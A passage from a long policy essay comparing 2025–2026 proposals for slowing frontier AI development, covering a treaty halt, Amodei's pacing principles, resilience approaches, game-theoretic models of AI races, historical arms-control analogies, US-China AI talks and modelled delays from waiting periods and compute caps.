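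Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty they propose doesn't exist. They would build it in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building between governments, as past arms-control negotiators did. Even a signed treaty could fail if a state ran a secret project, or if somebody found a route to superintelligence that needs few chips. Delay makes failure more likely. In November 2025 they judged the treaty technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but by their own figure for algorithmic progress, developers can now get the same capability from about a third of the computation.

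Monitoring chips and researchers would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is more dangerous for freedom, since one person or ten might be the first to control an aligned superintelligence, with almost no public oversight. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off, the halt would bring the surveillance and prevent very little.

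### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to slow down but not stop. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and added that progress would "still seem fast". He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the US seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

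In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for American legislation. The law should require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and host the outside evaluators. It should also set a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, and control how fast the most capable models advance. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei wants these requirements to be a minimum. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be liable for harm it carelessly caused.

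The speed limit is the easiest of the five to quantify. Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, whereas Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Lifland and colleagues suggested about nine months, at least three times as long as the law would require.

Congress is the main actor, although Amodei hopes companies will move first, in what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The tactic works best for a company in the lead, and he admits that leading also speeds up the field.

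The programme depends on Amodei's belief that careful companies can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and accepts that it works fairly well for today's systems. But he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, a race to adopt them won't protect anyone. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would make that judgement itself, and it would lose a great deal of money by stopping.

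Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar doubt about the September essay. He agrees that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely and that nothing about AI is inevitable. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The November principles partly meet this objection because they would bind Anthropic by law, but Anthropic proposed them itself and knows which rules it can easily follow.

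### Resilience without drastic measures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think all of this starts from a mistaken picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they describe AI as a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. However quickly researchers invent new methods, organisations take years to adopt them. Factory owners needed decades to get much benefit from electricity because they had to rebuild their factories around it. Hospitals and banks will be slower still to trust AI with decisions that can kill or ruin people.

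Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would hire more technical experts, collect reports of incidents and protect whistleblowers. Defenders would concentrate on the places where attacks arrive. A language model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the information to tell whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so email filters and web browsers are in a better position to stop the fraud than the company that trained the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to preserve competition, including from models that anyone can download. They argue that if governments license only a few developers, a failure at one can hurt everybody.

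Participants in this programme can act independently. A hospital can prepare for failures of its AI tools without waiting for a ministry, and neither needs China's consent. Most of the measures would also be useful if the programme's assumptions about how dangerous AI is turned out to be wrong.

They might not be enough in that case. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may get some technologies, such as biological weapons, that are much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as it may in computer security, AI systems could learn to attack before anyone has repaired all the weak points. Slow adoption is also least plausible inside the AI companies. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding without the company having to rebuild any factories. If the most dangerous change happens in AI research, slow adoption by cautious hospitals and banks won't delay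 it.

### Where the programmes contradict one another

| Programme | Should development stop? | Must China agree first? | What happens to frontier research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | It should slow down, then pause for years at expert level | Yes in the original story, no in the August proposals | Companies publish it |
| Treaty halt | Yes, perhaps for decades | Yes | Governments ban much of it |
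| Amodei's principles | No, but it should slow down | No | Companies continue it, with evaluators watching |
| Resilience | No | No | It continues, partly in the open |

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while Lifland and colleagues say the US government could order one today with almost no preparation. Much of this conflict comes from the word "pause". Lifland and colleagues mean a temporary order to American companies, which the government can enforce. Amodei's reasons apply mostly to a larger and longer pause. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. A halt that included China and that both sides could verify would address much of his worry about authoritarian states, but not his other two reasons, which concern whether a pause is desirable. On feasibility, Scher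 and colleagues agree with him that no government is ready to sign an agreement to halt. They think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, but Amodei doesn't plan on that happening.

On China, the quarrel is partly about a fact that somebody could measure. Scher and colleagues think that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so China has to be in the agreement from the start. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies learn a good deal from American ones, by training on the outputs of their models and by stealing their algorithms. If that is right, an American slowdown also slows China, and the US can safely begin alone. The more China's progress depends on American work, the less the order matters. (Whether either country would in fact agree to slow down is a separate question.)

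The dispute about how long to wait is harder to settle. Alexander says a halt of several decades would collapse before researchers had finished. Scher and colleagues say even five years might not be enough, and they call relying on AI systems to do the alignment research faster an "irresponsible gamble". Both could be right, in which case neither plan would work.

Some of the plans can't be combined. Governments can't require companies to publish their algorithms and also forbid anyone to spread them. A person who campaigned successfully for Plan A's transparency would make the treaty halt harder to enforce, because inspectors can't make people forget an algorithm once it is public.

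### What follows from the disagreement

Experts may disagree about the plan because there are several competing ones, though people sometimes take the disagreement to mean there is none. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, New Jersey's delegates presented a rival to Virginia's resolutions within a few weeks, and the convention argued over the two plans until it reached a compromise in July.

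The plans conflict much less in their early steps than in their later ones. This weakens a better argument for despair, which is that contradictory plans can't all be right, so people who back different ones may cancel out each other's work. That could well happen with the later steps. For the early ones, Plan A calls for governments to track chips, protect whistleblowers and build up their own expertise. Scher and colleagues would begin with openness between governments. Amodei wants outsiders inside the companies and, according to Mowshowitz, supports a bill on chip security. Narayanan and Kapoor want incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In 2025 they and members of the AI Futures Project published a list of shared views, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which says that alignment is unsolved and that governments need to know more about what AI companies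 are doing. Someone who can't tell which plan is right could still help governments learn more about those companies.

The claim that there is no plan is much stronger for alignment itself. None of the four programmes contains a tested method for aligning a superintelligence. Plan A would leave most of the problem to AI researchers that don't yet exist, and only speculates about what they would find. Scher and colleagues would wait for a mature science of alignment. Amodei trusts companies to improve their methods in time, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that safety depends on a breakthrough. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for this part therefore still holds. The programmes offer a plan for the politics of AI, but for superintelligence they mostly provide time in which somebody might find a method.

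Having a plan also doesn't mean being able to carry it out. In the AI Futures Project's suggestions for further work, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, lists half a dozen rival proposals, including one from OpenAI and one from the White House. He says that nobody has publicly worked through any of them in nearly as much depth as Plan A. But neither Larsen's colleagues nor the researchers at MIRI can sign a treaty. Amodei can give orders to one company, which is why only his programme is already partly in force. Anthropic has brought in embedded evaluators, adopted its 14-day wait and postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. When people say that nobody has a plan, they often mean that nobody in charge has adopted one, which is a political complaint and not a reason to think that the steps wouldn't work.

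Alexander defends writing plans that nobody has adopted by citing the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change comes in a crisis and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. Madison's preparation in 1787 fits this, though one success proves little, and most plans prepared for a crisis are probably never used. Plan A puts the chance of something like its plan happening at 5–20%, slightly higher than the estimate in its own comparison of plans. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He thinks people could probably solve alignment if governments carried out Plan A really well. But he expects overall that "we are not going to solve these problems in time", mostly because he doubts that governments will do it.

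## Whether the race to build AI can be slowed or stopped

Kokotajlo doubts that governments will choose to act. A more sweeping doubt is that their choice would make no difference, because if one country or company held back, somebody else would build the technology anyway. The argument has four steps:

1. Very capable AI is worth an enormous amount, in money and military power, to whoever has it.
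2. Many companies and countries could build it.
3. If one of them abstains, another will therefore overtake it.
4. So abstaining changes who builds the technology but not whether anyone does.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the competitive argument for AI's inevitability to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge published the first claim that a technological "singularity" was inevitable, mostly because technology seemed to be accelerating. In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge added that the prize was so large that people would stop at nothing to reach it first. Fisher and Severini contrast this with a more modest view they find in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work, that superintelligence is likely if it is possible at all and technology keeps improving. They also point out that the belief in inevitability itself creates competitive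 pressure, since anyone who is sure that somebody will build the technology has a reason to try to be first.

According to O'Sullivan, investors fund AI because it seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Some of the momentum that people cite as evidence that AI is inevitable therefore comes from the belief that it is. The momentum is still real for a company that has to compete with it.

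*On Inevitability* (2026) objects to the word "inevitable" because almost anything will happen over a million years. It suggests attaching a number of years to the claim, as in "10-inevitable". The time frame matters for slowing AI because a technology that is certain to arrive within a century might still be delayed by twenty years.

The essay also disputes the first step, arguing that the prize is an illusion because people who lose control of a superintelligence won't own the wealth it creates. This will persuade only those who already believe in the danger. The essay adds that rich countries give up valuable things all the time, and cites nuclear power and new housing. That is an exaggeration, since China builds reactors quickly. The comparison also leaves out the fear of rivals that drives the race, because a country that builds too few houses isn't threatened by one that builds more.

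Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't quite follow. When a developer drops out, only some of its staff and money go to its rivals, so the rivals may reach transformative AI later. But most of the argument depends on the third step, and whether that step is true depends on what the other players want.

### Three kinds of race

Suppose two players, A and B, can each hold back or race. They could be companies or countries. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is A's result and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

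In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would most like to race alone, but both would rather hold back together than race together.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race to build AI or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races either way, B does the same for the same reason, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Promises to hold back don't help, because each player gains by breaking them, but a penalty above 1 for racing makes holding back the better choice whatever the other player does. The remedy is an enforceable agreement, which requires a way to detect cheating.

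Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes avoid racing without an enforcer. Suppose each threatens to race forever if the other races even once. Cheating then brings 4 once and 1 in every later round, while restraint brings 3 every time. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if each player values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But the threat is useless if the winner of one round gets a permanent lead, and many people expect superintelligence to give one.

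The second game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. Here the players think superintelligence is dangerous, so neither wants to build it if the other doesn't. The only change to the table is that 3 and 4 have swapped places.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
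| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither player now gains by racing if the other holds back, but each may still race for fear that the other will. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* to A on average and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. A should therefore hold back if *q* is above one half. Public commitments, inspections and a common starting date can make each side confident enough that the other will hold back, so no punishment is needed.

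In the third game, A has the same preferences as in the stag hunt, but B wants to race whatever A does. B may not believe in the danger, or may think the prize is worth the risk.

| Determined racer | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 3 |

B races, so A races too. Reassuring B would not help, because B isn't racing out of fear. B would also refuse a voluntary agreement, since it gets 3 if both race and only 1 if both hold back. A therefore has to change what B wants or what B can do. A could try to convince B of the danger, which would turn the game back into a stag hunt. A could also compensate B, since mutual restraint would gain A 3 and lose B 2 (if their payoffs can be compared), but this works only if A can check that B keeps the bargain. Or some authority could penalise racing, though the penalty would have to be above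 3, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it only has to be above 1.

The third step of the inevitability argument, that whoever abstains is overtaken, is true in the first and third games, but not in a stag hunt once each player is confident that the other will also abstain.

### Which race this is

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky says that AI is not a coordination problem. The situation he describes is very close to the third game. He says people who think it is unethical to work at an AI company treat racing like littering, where everyone would be better off if everyone stopped. But in his view, too many players in AI don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and he suspects others would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business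 in history. If Anthropic left the race, he expects its rivals would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit more easily. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, raised two objections. The first was that in 2019 or 2021 there were only a few serious developers, all with leaders who were fairly anxious about AI, so restraint by one might have encouraged restraint by the others. Karnofsky partly agreed. Wiblin also suggested that today's leaders may be more worried in private than they admit. Karnofsky replied that he hears much of what the big players say in private, and that almost nothing would change if everyone suddenly said what they thought. He admitted he would have "egg on my face" if everyone secretly wanted to slow down, but said he would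 be very surprised if that were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China.

Karnofsky discloses that he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and his argument helps justify what Anthropic does. The argument also rests largely on his impression of people he knows, which outsiders can't check.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that automation deliberately. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Leo Gao of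 OpenAI added that going slower would give people much-needed time but that no actor is willing to stop alone. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement would help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In a stag hunt, such knowledge is useful in itself, because a player who knows that the others are worried too has less reason to fear that they will not cooperate.

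The statement is good evidence that Karnofsky's description doesn't fit everyone near the top of these companies, since Zuckerberg's chief scientist signed it. It is weaker evidence about the race itself. The signatories asked for tools and did not promise to stop, so they gave up little by signing, and employees don't decide what their companies do. The best-known signatories work for American companies and can't speak for Chinese developers. The statement is also consistent with all three games. Even in the third table, Player A would truthfully report competitive pressure not to slow down alone, but that pressure comes from a rival who would race anyway.

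One determined competitor who can keep up is enough to keep the others racing, so more signatures from worried people would not settle whether the race can be slowed. That depends on how the least worried of the capable competitors would behave if the rest held back, which nobody has tested. The heads of five large developers called for a slowdown in September, which makes the American part of the race look more like one of the first two games than it did in 2025. But a chief executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for everyone to slow down and then be tempted to cheat.

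This uncertainty matters less for companies within one country, because a law with large enough penalties works in all three games. It applies to every company, whether or not it wants to race. Karnofsky sees no way to get risk really low unless governments make everyone follow the same rules. His argument is about what people can achieve by abstaining voluntarily, and people misuse it when they cite it to show that nobody can stop the race. The problem is harder between countries, because no government has authority over both the United States and China.

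### People, chips and buildings

A rival that wants to race also needs the means to do so. Wiblin argues that governments could stop AI because it depends on a small number of experts and factories. He adds that the machines cost tens of billions of dollars and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. The factories depend on even fewer suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the equipment that prints the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips.

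*On Inevitability* draws the same conclusion from how the industry works. The essay counts only two frontier companies, both in one city, whose researchers move between them and adopt the same methods at about the same time. This omits at least Google DeepMind, but the general point holds. The essay compares AI with nuclear weapons, which Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted and which even North Korea managed to build. There was more reason in 1960 to call the spread of nuclear weapons unstoppable than there is now to say the same of superintelligence, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

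This makes the second step of the inevitability argument, that many could build the technology, look false for the next few years. It also gives a government some power over a rival determined to race. Wiblin thinks that if China did not want to slow down, the US could share its technical evidence of the danger, offer concessions such as looser limits on chip exports, threaten to retaliate or to race and win, and, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects. These are the remedies for the third game. The threats are the most likely to backfire, because a country that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres and hurry.

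Experts are probably the least reliable point of control on Wiblin's list, because AI systems already write most of the code at a company like Anthropic and are taking over more of the research. Chips are harder to replace, but there are three serious objections to relying on them.

Controls on chips would become less effective over time because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to build a given AI system. Suppose that reaching a dangerous level of capability takes 100,000 advanced chips today. If the computation needed keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then after about eight years it would take only 16 chips, the most that their proposed treaty would leave unmonitored. Controls could therefore provide a useful delay, but not a permanent solution. The computation needed may also fall more slowly under controls, since researchers need a lot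 of computing power to find better algorithms.

A finished model is a computer file, so someone can also steal it and skip the cost of training. Karnofsky says that if others can steal a company's models, the company has almost no chance of slowing down when things get frightening. Copying a model by training on its answers is slower but doesn't require a break-in. Theft and copying matter most for misuse, because a criminal needs only one dangerous model. They matter less for the race to superintelligence, because a thief can catch up with the leader but can't get ahead by theft alone, and if the leader stops there is nothing new to steal. The thief would also need many chips to run enough copies of the model to automate research.

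The last objection is that a slowdown would be hard to verify. Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than they can find out what it is being used for, since the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. They may not know who is using it, either. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions that Chinese organisations rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November. Governments would also have to let a rival's inspectors near valuable secrets. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the world doesn't yet have the technical and governance tools to slow down the whole frontier.

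Verification seems to me the most serious of the three, but it is also where deliberate work could make the most difference. Chip supply could become a problem too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of the American chips it is allowed to buy, because it is building its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind, but if it catches up, the US and its allies will no longer control every advanced chip factory.

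### Three technologies that people restrained

People have restrained valuable or powerful technologies before. How well the restraints worked depended largely on what someone could gain by breaking the rules, whether others would notice, and whether there was a good substitute.

| Technology | Gain from breaking the rules | Chance of detection | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Modest profits | High, from air samples | Good and affordable |
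| Biological weapons | Possible military advantage | Low | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Human germline editing | Fame, perhaps some money | Low until somebody talks | Embryo selection for most couples |
| Frontier AI | Huge profits and military power | High for large data centres, lower for what they do | Existing and specialised AI, for many uses |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was a great success. Scientists had found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments ended that use. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls.

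The incentives to cut CFCs were unusually favourable. The American government estimated that cutting them would benefit the US far more than it cost, even if no other country joined. DuPont, the largest producer, began to support international controls in 1986 and stood to profit from selling the replacements. To draw in less willing countries, the treaty barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the switch. Verification also worked. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for about five years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

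A few firms supply most AI, as a few once supplied most CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol's trade rules show how a treaty can put pressure on a reluctant country. But giving up CFCs cost little, and nobody could use them to dominate a rival. Air samples can also reveal a CFC violation anywhere on Earth, and no equivalent test exists for AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows why an agreement to slow or stop AI could fail without inspections. It opened for signature in 1972 and banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it gave nobody the power to inspect. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, when the US already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its own programme to tens of thousands of employees, hiding much of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979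 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had been convinced that the Americans had a secret programme too.

So the convention worked for a country that had already decided to give up its biological weapons, but it didn't stop one that wanted to keep them. The third game predicts this, though Alibek's fear fits a stag hunt better, and honest inspections might have calmed it. AI has a similar military attraction, and permitted AI work is hard to tell from forbidden work, just as a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. The main difference is that a data centre using as much electricity as a city is harder to hide than a laboratory. If more efficient algorithms shrink the data centre, AI will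 become more like biological weapons in this respect too.

Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 agreed that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until they knew much more about the technique's safety, and about 70 countries prohibit it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos, and a third child followed. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Nobody has announced another such birth, but the restraint may be weakening, since an American start-up, Preventive, said in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to research the technique.

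The case of embryo editing shows that experts can hold each other back without a treaty, at least for a while, when there is little to gain. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease don't need editing, because doctors can select an unaffected embryo instead. AI companies have much more to gain, so professional disapproval alone is unlikely to stop them. A single violation would also matter more, since He Jiankui's experiment affected three children, while one misaligned superintelligence could affect everybody. On the other hand, a rogue scientist can edit embryos in a fertility clinic, but building a frontier model still requires much larger facilities.

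None of the three is a close match for AI. The incentives against restraint are stronger for AI than for any of them. For now, limits on AI are easier to verify than limits on biological weapons or germline editing, at least where they apply to the buildings that house it. AI also has substitutes for some purposes, since a hospital that wants help reading scans doesn't need a superintelligence, though a military that wants to outthink its rival may not accept a substitute.

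### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI since November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California. A year later they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings between September and November 2026. They put part of what they agreed in writing, but none of it commits either country to slow AI development.

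During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh among the eight results. The White House published nearly the same commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ mainly in that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and schedules the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November.

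Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Such contacts are a reasonable start in a stag hunt, because each side needs to learn what the other fears, but they help much less in the other two games.

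The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records only Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, and doesn't mention a meeting of the new dialogue. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Even a detailed version would restrict only how armies use AI, so companies could keep improving it as fast as they liked.

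People who say the race can't be slowed usually name China as the country that would refuse, but nobody can infer that from the talks so far, because the United States has not proposed a slowdown. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's request doesn't prove that China would hold back, since its companies are behind, which gives it good reason to ask the United States to slow down.

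The US also tightened its limits on chip exports three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and said this competition would not affect the military agreement. Wiblin suggests offering China looser chip limits, among other concessions, in return for restraint, and the US can still make that offer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unfinished business, according to AsiaOne, is about tariffs.

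## How much time a company or a law could gain

A company can slow down without waiting for the US and Chinese governments to agree, and a law can slow every company in one country. The time either gains depends on which part of AI research it slows.

Frontier companies improve their models in a loop. Researchers, who now include AI systems, think of possible improvements and write the code to test them. The company's chips run the tests. Whatever works goes into training the next model, which then helps with the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the research part of this loop with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

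speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI systems. Doubling the labour alone makes progress only 46% faster, because the extra researchers have to share the same chips. Halving the computing power alone makes progress 27% slower. If both change by the same factor, the speed of progress changes by that factor too.

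### Four ways to slow the loop

A company can delay a training run, as Anthropic did when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The delay postpones one new model, but the rest of the loop continues, because researchers can keep testing ideas with the models they have and may be able to use the chips that the training run would have occupied.

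A waiting period delays the last step, when the company starts using the new model in its own research. The company may train and sell the model, but for a fixed time its researchers can use only an older one. The effect is small while AI contributes little to research and grows as AI takes over the work.

A cap on computing power for AI research limits how many ideas a company can test. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable and 19% on serving customers. If a law limited the first share to 15%, progress would fall to about half its former speed by Greenblatt's formula, assuming the amount of labour stayed the same. If AIs did all the research, the cap would cut labour as well, because AIs also run on chips, and progress would fall to less than a quarter of its former speed.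 Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

A cap on computation does less to slow ideas that need few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two well-known language models, estimated the computation used to develop each one, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. This objection is stronger against a limit on the size of each experiment than against a limit on a company's total computation, because small experiments also count toward the total.

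A regulator can block a model until the company shows that it is safe. Depending on the rules, the block can apply to training, the company's own use of the model, or its release. It lasts until auditors accept the company's safety argument, so it gains no time if they accept the argument at once and becomes a halt if nobody can make a convincing one.

### The modelled delays

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates what Anthropic's two voluntary steps would achieve, and what the longer waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to require would achieve. The ratios in the table are calculated from those estimates, with the length of one wait or one delay as the "day of restraint".

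| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Days gained per day of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | 0.7–1 |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 1.7–1.8 |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | 1 |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 2 |
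| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | 0.05–0.07 |

By this measure, a day of waiting gains at least ten times as much as a day of delayed training. But the two aren't directly comparable, because a waiting period recurs with every model and the training delay happens once. Suppose there are six more generations of models before the milestone. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days and gain four weeks, or a third of a day for each day of waiting. Six training delays would gain about two weeks if their effects added up, so the waiting periods would still gain more, but only about twice as much in total.

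The AI Futures Project gets such figures by simulating a loop in which better AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. It models a policy as weakening one of the links in this loop, then compares when AI reaches a milestone with and without the policy. Since nobody knows how strong the links are, the simulation produces a wide range of possible delays, and Lifland reports the middle of that range.

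A simpler version of the loop shows why a 14-day wait can gain more than 14 days. Suppose the speed of research depends only on how good the models in use are. A short waiting period then delays a milestone by approximately

length of the wait × ln(speed of research at the milestone ÷ speed at the start)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If research has become 2.7 times as fast by the time of the milestone, the delay equals one wait. If it has become 7.4 times as fast, the delay equals two. Using a model that is two weeks out of date costs a company more when two weeks of progress make a bigger difference. This is only a sketch of the mechanism, and the project's own simulation has many more parts.

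Lifland's estimates for the 60–90-day period are generous in assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland also assumes that Anthropic's 14-day wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, although Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment and only for models that advance the frontier. Lifland thinks the simulation's figure for the training delay is slightly too low.

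The results also depend on how much AI systems already contribute to research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its more productive researchers more chips. If less of the acceleration comes from AI labour, a waiting period achieves less and a cap achieves more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives computing power an even larger role. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model assumes that better software alone can't produce runaway progress, and such progress is what many people who want a slowdown fear most.

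### Whether six weeks is a long time

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China.

This and Lifland's estimate of two or three days can both be right, because a delay can be expensive for a company and still gain the public very little time. Amodei is describing six weeks in which Anthropic could have been selling a better model. Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, and the delay is small because the research continues.

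A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that the delay set Anthropic back less than it appears. Companies refine a model after pretraining it, so Anthropic might have just finished a pretraining run and needed its chips for refinement anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a sham, because Amodei had promised the pause so publicly. A third pointed out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. That could matter more than the delay itself, because it reduces the labour in Greenblatt's formula and adds to the labour on safety.

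Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, after Anthropic had decided on it, and says no incident prompted the decision. He would postpone the training further if necessary, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström is unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland calls the 14 days "non-negligible", partly because the company gets practice with a rule whose waiting period it could later lengthen.

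### Caps or safety cases

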